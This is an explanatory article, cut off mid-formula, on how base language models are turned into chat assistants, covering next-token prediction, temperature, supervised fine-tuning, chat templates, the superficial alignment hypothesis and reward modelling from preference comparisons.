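# How base language models are turned into chat assistants, and what this does to the text they write

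## What a base model does, and what an assistant needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and developers train these models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. It turns the base model into a chat model, which treats the text it receives as a request and replies to it.

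Post-training uses a small fraction of the data that pretraining uses, but it changes how the model writes. A chat model's answers to the same question resemble each other more than a base model's continuations do. They also share habits of wording and layout, and software that detects machine-written text flags them more often.

### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and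 −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A program produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

Pretraining needs no human grader, because the training text supplies the right answer at every position: the token its author wrote next. The model's surprise at that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to it. If the author wrote "all", the surprise in the example is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits; if the author wrote "that", it is 3.64 bits. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average surprise over all T predictions, a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

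L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or politeness, but it has a definite best answer, which we can identify using two further quantities.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The same textbook's chapter on *n-gram language models*, an older kind that counts short runs of words, works this out for a race of eight horses. Their chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 2 bits. With eight equally likely horses it would be 3 bits. Now suppose an observer wrongly believes that all eight are equally likely. This observer's average surprise is 3 bits, when 2 would have been enough. The extra bit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true distribution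 p from the believed one m:

D(p‖m) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/m(x)] = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

It is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. The order also matters, and swapping p and m changes the result for the same race to 1.25 bits.

The average surprise of a language model on human text is the entropy of that text plus the KL divergence of the text from the model. Training can reduce only the second part, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in human writing. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the most likely word can do much worse. Suppose that after some phrase 70 writers in 100 put "the" and 30 put "a". A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average surprise of 0.88 bits. One that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average surprise of 2.00 bits, because its surprise is so high whenever a writer puts "a". A well-trained base model, sampled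 without adjusting its probabilities, therefore reproduces the spread of human writing, including its minority choices, mistakes and dull stretches.

Researchers usually report how well a model predicts a text as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the average surprise is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is safest to compare models that split it the same way.

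Base models predict existing text better than the chat models made from them. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of where language models differ in their predictions, perplexity (lower is better) rose by more than 4 from Llama-7B to its chat version, and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to a version trained on human preferences. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models also predicted human responses better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small, 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models on the study's effect-size scale, but they held across model families and sizes.

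### Temperature

Most systems adjust a language model's probabilities before sampling, commonly with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program divides every score by τ before applying softmax. The table gives Jurafsky and Martin's probabilities for the four-word example, with the entropy of each column added.

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 (plain) | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
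| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 0.28 | 1.34 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

As τ approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time. The same prompt then always gives the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling can instead produce odd tokens from the tail of the distribution, because each is improbable but there are tens of thousands of them. If the tokens that would derail a sentence hold 2% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one over 100 tokens is 87%. Temperatures somewhat below 1 reduce this risk but also reduce variety. Other common methods cut off the tail.

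Temperature changes only how a model samples text, while post-training changes the model's weights. Both can make the output less varied, so comparing a base model with a chat model is of little use unless both use the same sampling settings.

### Continuing a text and answering a person

As an invented example, suppose a model is given only the question "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" A base model might continue with "It's my mother's and she is back on Sunday", then a username, a date and three replies of uneven quality, because questions like this often open a forum thread. Or it might add nine more household questions, as if writing a quiz sheet. A chat model would tell the person to let the wax harden, scrape it off and iron the cloth between sheets of paper, and then it would stop.

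Recorded outputs from base models look much the same. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows how a base version of Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, responded to the instruction "List three causes of World War I." It produced text resembling a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013. On other prompts it repeated variations of one question, though the temperature of 0.1 in these runs makes such loops more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave a far larger base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a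 chat model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences.

The larger base model gave the right answer in its first three words but kept writing. During pretraining, the end-of-text token marks the end of a document, and a web page rarely ends after one fact. Similarly, transcripts in the training data contain every speaker's lines, so a base model given half a conversation will readily write both sides of the rest.

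A base model also does not reliably treat a request as something to carry out. The post-training chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints two failures from OpenAI's early GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. A careful prompt can prevent some of these failures. If the text reads "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the likely next tokens are "Charles" and then "Darwin", because an answer follows that layout in human text. Adding a few solved examples helps further, and can help even when their answers are wrong, which suggests that the examples mainly convey the task and the format.

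Results like these underlie the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, and he expects it to hold for light post-training recipes but to fit less well where developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

A steady character is harder to get from a prompt. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked small open models the same questions about inner life at many points in their training. For the one-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, 29% of continuations mentioned AI systems in the third person. When the prompt was a plain question and answer, only 0.8% were written in the first person as an AI. Of the model's 765 first-person statements as an AI, 74% came where the prompt had set up a story about a chatbot. After post-training, the ratio of first-person statements as an AI to third-person mentions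 of AI was about thirty times higher.

The assistant's helpful manner seems to predate chat training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two chat models that corresponds to the assistant character. Pushing the matching base models along this direction shifted their self-descriptions towards helpful kinds of people. It appears that the models had already picked up the character from human text during pretraining, and that being an AI was added later.

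An assistant also needs to refuse some requests. A base model given a question about how to embezzle money may continue with a warning or with advice on fake expense reports. How often it produces each depends on its training text, and the training loss does not favor the warning.

### The stages of the conversion

Developers usually add what a base model lacks in roughly the same order. They start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example conversations and teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Šekrst estimates that SFT for OLMo 2 used about 0.65 billion tokens; pretraining used 4 trillion. Developers then train the model on preferences, using judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language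 model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

### A blurred border

The distinction between a base model trained on human text and a chat model trained on examples was clearer in 2020 than it is now, because chatbot output has spread across the web, where developers collect training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such output in the training data of recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. It likens OpenAI's older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the supply.

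The amount of chatbot text in training data varies. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections. It never occurs in the Pile, a 2020 corpus of some 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that includes chatbot transcripts, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2. She had expected the transcripts in Dolma to make the base model talk more like an assistant as training went on, but how often it spoke in the first person as an AI rose early and then stayed flat.

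Deliberate additions to the training data matter more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them for a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the model goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion more, and it is still called a base model afterwards. Instructions with their answers make up 6.1% of the midtraining mix, including data first compiled for the supervised fine-tuning of the Tülu 3 chat models. Another 8.3% is thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before an answer. More than half of the midtraining tokens come from sources labelled synthetic, which also include rewritten mathematics, code and quiz questions.

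The developers included instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining because these improved results. In a trial run on an earlier version of the mix, they raised the average score on base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Ettinger and colleagues separated the messages with blank lines and left the special tokens that mark the start and end of a speaker's turn for fine-tuning. When these tokens were in the midtraining data, the model scattered them through its output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers.

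The text a recent base model writes is therefore less representative of human writing than one would expect from the theory of next-token prediction. Part of the conversion to a chat assistant has already happened in the base model, so comparing it with its chat version probably understates how far the chat model has moved from human text.

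## Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, now on conversations in which an assistant answers a person. Developers also use a lower learning rate than in pretraining, so the weights change in smaller steps. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter lists OLMo 2's peak learning rate as 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

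### The chat template

A model reads a conversation as one string of tokens, so the string has to show who is speaking. A chat template is a small program that writes the conversation in a fixed layout and labels each message with a role. The system role holds instructions and information from the developer, such as a character to play or today's date. The user and assistant roles hold the two sides of the conversation. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends.

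In the RLHF Book's example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts each message between its markers and ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then continues the string, which produces the reply.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, points out that a chat model still continues text. If a program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may extend the user's message instead of answering it. Developers can also write the first words of a reply and leave the turn open for the model to continue.

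Markers differ between models, even ones fine-tuned from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### Which tokens count

A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens. In one of the guide's training examples, the user asks "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the assistant answers "The sun." If every word, punctuation mark and marker is one token, the exchange has 17 tokens. The first 13 are the question, its two markers and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The last four are "The", "sun", the full stop and the marker that ends the turn.

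Developers usually count the loss on those four tokens only. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write this with a mask, m, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. Dividing by the number of counted tokens, M, gives the average surprise per counted token, which is the figure that Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a program for fine-tuning, reports during training:

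L = −(1/M) · Σᵢ mᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the whole string. The table applies the formula to the example, with invented probabilities for the model before and after training.

| Token | Mask | Probability before | Surprise (bits) | Probability after | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tokens up to the start of the reply | 0 | not counted | | not counted | |
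| The | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| sun | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| . | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| end-of-turn marker | 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Average (L) | | | 3.49 | | 0.39 |

Each update raises the score of the token in the demonstration and lowers the scores of the other tokens. With natural logarithms, the upward push on the demonstrated token's score equals 1 minus its current probability, which is 0.5 for "sun" and 0.999 for the end-of-turn marker. SFT therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the base model gave a low probability, and hardly at all on tokens it would almost certainly have written anyway.

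The 13 masked tokens still affect training, because the model's predictions for the reply depend on what it computes while reading them. Training can therefore change how the model processes a question, even though its predictions of the question's words do not count toward the loss.

When a conversation contains several assistant replies, developers can train the model to produce all of them or only the last. If they choose only the last, they can still cover every reply by splitting a conversation with five replies into five training examples, each ending at a different reply.

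### Learning to stop

In the worked example, the end-of-turn marker accounts for about 10 of the 14 bits of surprise before training. Pretraining gives a base model little or no reason to predict this marker, but every demonstration ends with it, so SFT raises its probability at points where a reply is complete. Its probability stays low in the middle of a sentence, where the demonstrations have other tokens. When the deployed model produces the marker, the program running the model stops sampling and waits for the user.

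Base models already have an end-of-text token, and some chat templates reuse it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a separate end-of-turn token because the existing one might carry other meanings from pretraining. The program generating the reply has to stop at the same token that the template uses. Hugging Face warns that replies from the Qwen base models may otherwise fail to end properly.

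Fine-tuning changes a model's answers early in training. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise in which students fine-tune the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on a small set of demonstrations and print its answers every 50 updates. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers and then stops.

### Who writes the demonstrations

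Developers at first relied mainly on people to write demonstrations. Human annotators wrote the 15,000 instruction–answer pairs in the Dolly dataset. Soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples, such as No Robots, gave some of the best results. Other developers had language models write the examples. A model wrote the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca, and a later cleaned version has answers by GPT-4. The RLHF Book finds that large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks, and that about a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for the later stages of training. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data are close to that size, at 939,344 conversations (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

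The masked loss treats every token of a demonstration as correct, so the model learns the style of the answers along with their content. The *LIMA* dataset reflects many small decisions about style. When collecting answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues dropped those under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters and those written in the first person. In articles from the how-to site wikiHow, they replaced the opening "This article" with "The following answer". They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it. A model trained on this dataset should tend to give fairly long, impersonal answers, whether or not the person asking wants them.

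When a stronger model writes the demonstrations, the model trained on them picks up its habits, including those from the stronger model's own post-training. An obvious example is the phrase "as an AI language model", which Šekrst found thousands of times per billion tokens in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. Other habits are specific to one dataset. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes SFT on synthetic examples of program-like reasoning. This training promoted tokens such as "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which reflect how the examples describe tasks more than the reasoning itself.

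SFT also shifts the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations come from one teacher with one tone, the model moves towards that teacher's range, which is narrower than the range of human writing as a whole.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format, of the many it has learned, to use with people. If SFT mostly teaches a manner of answering, a model should need few examples to learn it. Lambert's elicitation view, that post-training draws out what is already in the model, is similar.

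To test the hypothesis, researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. They judged the answers of the new model, LIMA, equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

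In tests on a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, while more examples of the same sort made little difference. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns although its fine-tuning data contained no such conversations, and it did this much better after the researchers added 30 example dialogues.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 good examples took a strong base model far, but crowd workers still preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's outright in 57% of cases. LIMA was even weaker at refusing harmful requests. It had only 13 examples of harmful or toxic requests in its training data, and it responded safely to just six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. A preference test compares whole answers, so it cannot show what fine-tuning changed within them.

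### Comparing base and chat models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They had a chat model answer a question, taking its most probable token each time. At every position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

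Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its three most likely. In three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. The chat model in one pair had been trained with RLHF, and those in the other two only with SFT.

The shifted tokens mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Tokens that carried facts mostly did not shift. In a sample answer about a Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and most details of its size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

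*Nudging* (2024) found, in tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, that the disagreements occur mainly where the base model is uncertain. This fits their concentration at the start of a reply, which could open in many ways. Once the text reads "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can go on to give the answer fluently.

Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get the same behaviour without any training. They wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and as few as three sample answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed some of their own chat versions on a test set of 1,000 instructions.

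The percentages overstate how similar the two models' texts would be, because the base model is given the chat model's answer so far at every step. Writing on its own, it would soon produce a different text. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of being the base model's top-ranked token, the two models would agree on all of the first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the differences cluster at the start. Ranks also don't capture changes in how spread out the probabilities are. If the top token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95, the position counts as unshifted, though sampling will produce other tokens far less often.

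Two later studies used similar measurements to compare SFT with reinforcement learning in models trained for reasoning. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT changed the base model's token choices much more broadly than reinforcement learning did, and a substantial part of the change seemed to affect what the model said and how it presented it, not only how it reasoned. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found smaller changes in rank and a lower KL divergence from the starting model after reinforcement learning than after SFT. These results from reasoning training may not apply to reinforcement learning on human preferences.

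### Training on answers alone

An and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data. Their method, Response Tuning, trains a base model on the assistant's answers, each preceded only by the marker that opens the turn. After training, the researchers gave the model requests in the usual template.

They compared Response Tuning with ordinary SFT on Alpaca, Dolly and the examples from *LIMA*. For Llama 3.1 8B, human evaluators accepted 87% to 97% of the answers after Response Tuning, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% after ordinary SFT. They rejected 95% of the untuned base model's answers. When evaluators compared answers from the two methods to the same instruction, they called 72% to 82% of the pairs a tie and mostly preferred ordinary SFT in the rest. The preferred SFT answers often had a format better suited to the request, such as a list when the request called for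 one.

Response Tuning worked for refusals too. An and colleagues mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests. The resulting models refused many unsafe requests, nearly as many as models trained on the full pairs. Training on refusals that included a description of the kind of request being declined was apparently enough for the models to associate refusals with such requests.

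These results suggest that the ability to match a request with a fitting answer is largely present in the base model, and that SFT makes answering the usual behavior. They do not show where the ability came from. The pretraining data of recent base models probably includes chatbot conversations, so the ability may derive from earlier chat models.

Neither method measurably added general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning before training on Alpaca, 56.2 after ordinary SFT and 54.1 after Response Tuning.

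### How much information a model needs

Critics of the hypothesis point out that scores on many tasks keep rising as developers add fine-tuning data. If the ability were already there, they argue, a few examples should be enough to reach the best score. Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a definition that researchers can measure:

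C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, given θ, is at least δ }

Here θ stands for the model's weights and P for a program that may use them. C is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches score δ. The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on C.

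The limits were low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The researchers used the model from before midtraining for these measurements, so the instruction data added at that stage cannot explain the result.

The definition is also compatible with the critics' view. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score only to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. So a good score can require little information even if the best possible score requires a great deal.

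Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured what full post-training adds. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the mathematics problems. Afterward, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Post-training made strong performance much easier to reach, and it also raised the best mathematics score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the post-training data of both models included the training sets for these tests.

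### What a model represents and what it answers

The studies so far mostly measure how well a chat model answers or how its wording changes. Laubrock instead asked whether post-training changes what a model picks up from a text, or how it uses that information in an answer. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock tested six open base models and their chat versions. The base models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and included versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and each set included both human and AI writing.

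Laubrock used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to measure what information about authorship was available inside the model. To measure the model's own answer, Laubrock asked it in German whether a human or an AI had written the text, and calculated a score by subtracting the log-probability of "Mensch" (human) from that of "KI" (AI).

To compare the two, Laubrock used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. It starts from the AUC, the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text:

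d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. d′ is 0 at chance. A d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs, and a negative d′ means the judge usually scores the human text as more AI-like. A judge's tendency to answer "human" does not affect d′, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount.

The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages (equivalent to ordering about 83% of pairs correctly), 2.66 for the newspaper segments (about 97%) and 3.70 for the summaries (over 99%). A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the differences lie largely in ordinary vocabulary and style.

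The models' own answers reflected little of this information. Many had a d′ near zero, and some had a clearly negative d′. The chat version of Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it gave the AI text the higher score in only 24% of pairs.

Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt for both versions, the chat model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). A drop of that size would take a model from ordering 50% of the pairs correctly to about 40%. Some models lost much more, such as Gemma 3 12B, whose d′ on the summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68, equivalent to going from ordering 88% of the pairs correctly to 68%.

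The average result depended less on the prompt's wording than the individual results did. The mean change across three wordings was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three. Most models also gave nearly every text the same one-word answer, so d′ here measures variation in their preferences that their answers mostly didn't show. Larger models may do better. In a pilot with the chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated human from AI messages fairly well, although it and GPT-5.4 each labelled at most 14% of their own messages as AI-written.

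Most of the fall appeared at SFT in the models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. On the summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model from Switzerland, went from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and then stayed near zero. OLMo 2 7B went from −0.12 to −0.50 and changed little afterwards.

Laubrock then looked for the change inside the network. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and a base model and its chat version have the same structure, so Laubrock could join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, combining the first 8 of 32 layers from the SFT version with the remaining layers from the base model was enough to remove the base model's ability, with a d′ of −0.50. The reverse combination had a d′ of 0.59. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers produced the full loss. If SFT had changed only how the model phrases its answers, the upper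 layers would be expected to determine the result.

Hybrids like these are imperfect evidence of where the change takes place, because they can behave differently from both of the models they come from, as the −0.50 for Apertus shows. A second experiment swapped internal states between the versions at selected tokens. Halfway up the network, swapping the states at the tokens of the text made no difference, while swapping those at the question and the answer cue after the text carried over the whole difference between the versions. SFT had therefore changed how the model used the text to answer the question.

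The results support one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Probes trained on the base model's activity at the text's tokens still worked on the chat model, which suggests that most of what the model had learned about such texts survived. But the change involved early layers and altered the judgement itself, not only the style of the answer. A count of shifted tokens can easily miss a changed judgement, because the judgement depends on a single word of the answer.

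### The opposite result for negated statements

SFT can also improve a judgement. Laubrock gave the same models true and false negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. In every base model, a probe told true from false perfectly, which gives the highest d′ this test allows, 4.54. Some of the base models still answered badly, and SFT corrected most of this problem. The table compares these results with the authorship results for the same two models.

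| Judgement | Model | Base model | After SFT | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI (textbook summaries) | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Human or AI (textbook summaries) | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| True or false (negated statements) | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| True or false (negated statements) | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

When statements about cities and countries were negated, the Apertus base model tended to rank false ones above true ones. It may have judged only whether the city and country matched and ignored the "not", since a probe trained on simple statements made that mistake. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly, so they could not improve on them.

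In OLMo 2, SFT made part of the repair by changing how the model represented the statement. When Laubrock copied the SFT model's internal states for the statement into the base model at layer 12, this alone carried over 82% of the improvement. The effect also appeared when the question came after the statement, so the model could not have used the question when encoding the statement. Here SFT had changed how the model encoded negation, which is hard to describe as a choice of format.

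The demonstrations may explain the opposite results. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none that asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements of German news articles. The d′ of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while a version trained with random labels stayed near zero on both.

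Training on the correct labels made the answers on chat messages worse than chance, at −0.58. The model applied the wording cues that distinguished AI from human news, but in informal messages those cues indicated the wrong author. A few thousand demonstrations can therefore determine how a model uses what it already represents, and can mislead it on a kind of text they do not cover. The experiment does not explain the fall that OLMo 2 had shown after its full fine-tuning, because training on the same 20,000 conversations without any authorship judgements did not reproduce it.

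## Preference comparisons and the reward model

After supervised fine-tuning, raters compare two or more model-written answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would choose.

### Why developers collect comparisons

Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Someone who could not write a clear explanation of inflation can often tell which of two explanations is clearer. Raters can therefore recognise answers better than any they could have written as demonstrations.

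Imitation also gives no signal about what to avoid. If the demonstration reads "The sun.", the token "moon" would make the answer false and "Sun" would only add a capital letter, but the loss treats both the same. A rater who compares "The moon." with "The Sun." provides that signal by choosing the second.

The answers that raters compare should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and the raters need to see them. Comparisons are also relative, so when both answers are wrong, the choice records only which one was less bad.

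Raters could score each answer, but developers mostly train on choices between answers. Many rating screens also ask how strong the preference is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

### How OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the template for this stage. InstructGPT is a group of chat models that OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how well they spotted harmful answers in a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, and over 96% were in English.

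The company built three sets of prompts: about 13,000 with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning. For each prompt in the second set, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons, and the whole set gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million.

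The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual contractor in at most about 84% of cases. OpenAI had also told the contractors to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes responded to a simple question by saying that it had no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned from the contractors' comparisons to score hedged answers higher.

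The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. The comparisons account for only part of this gain, because SFT alone did better than GPT-3 with a careful prompt. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores improved the results further.

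Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just fitted the tastes of the people who trained it. But both groups came from the same two agencies, and Ouyang and colleagues say their labellers do not represent everyone the models affect.

Human comparisons remain expensive. Lambert puts the price of a small contract at about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and their methods of collecting it. Many smaller projects use language models' judgements instead of human ones.

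### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. Nearly all developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The middle expression is the softmax function applied to two scores. Dividing its top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the form on the right. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22), or 0.73.

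The training loss is the model's surprise at the rater's actual choice, as in next-token prediction. Writing r_c for the score of the chosen answer and r_r for that of the rejected one:

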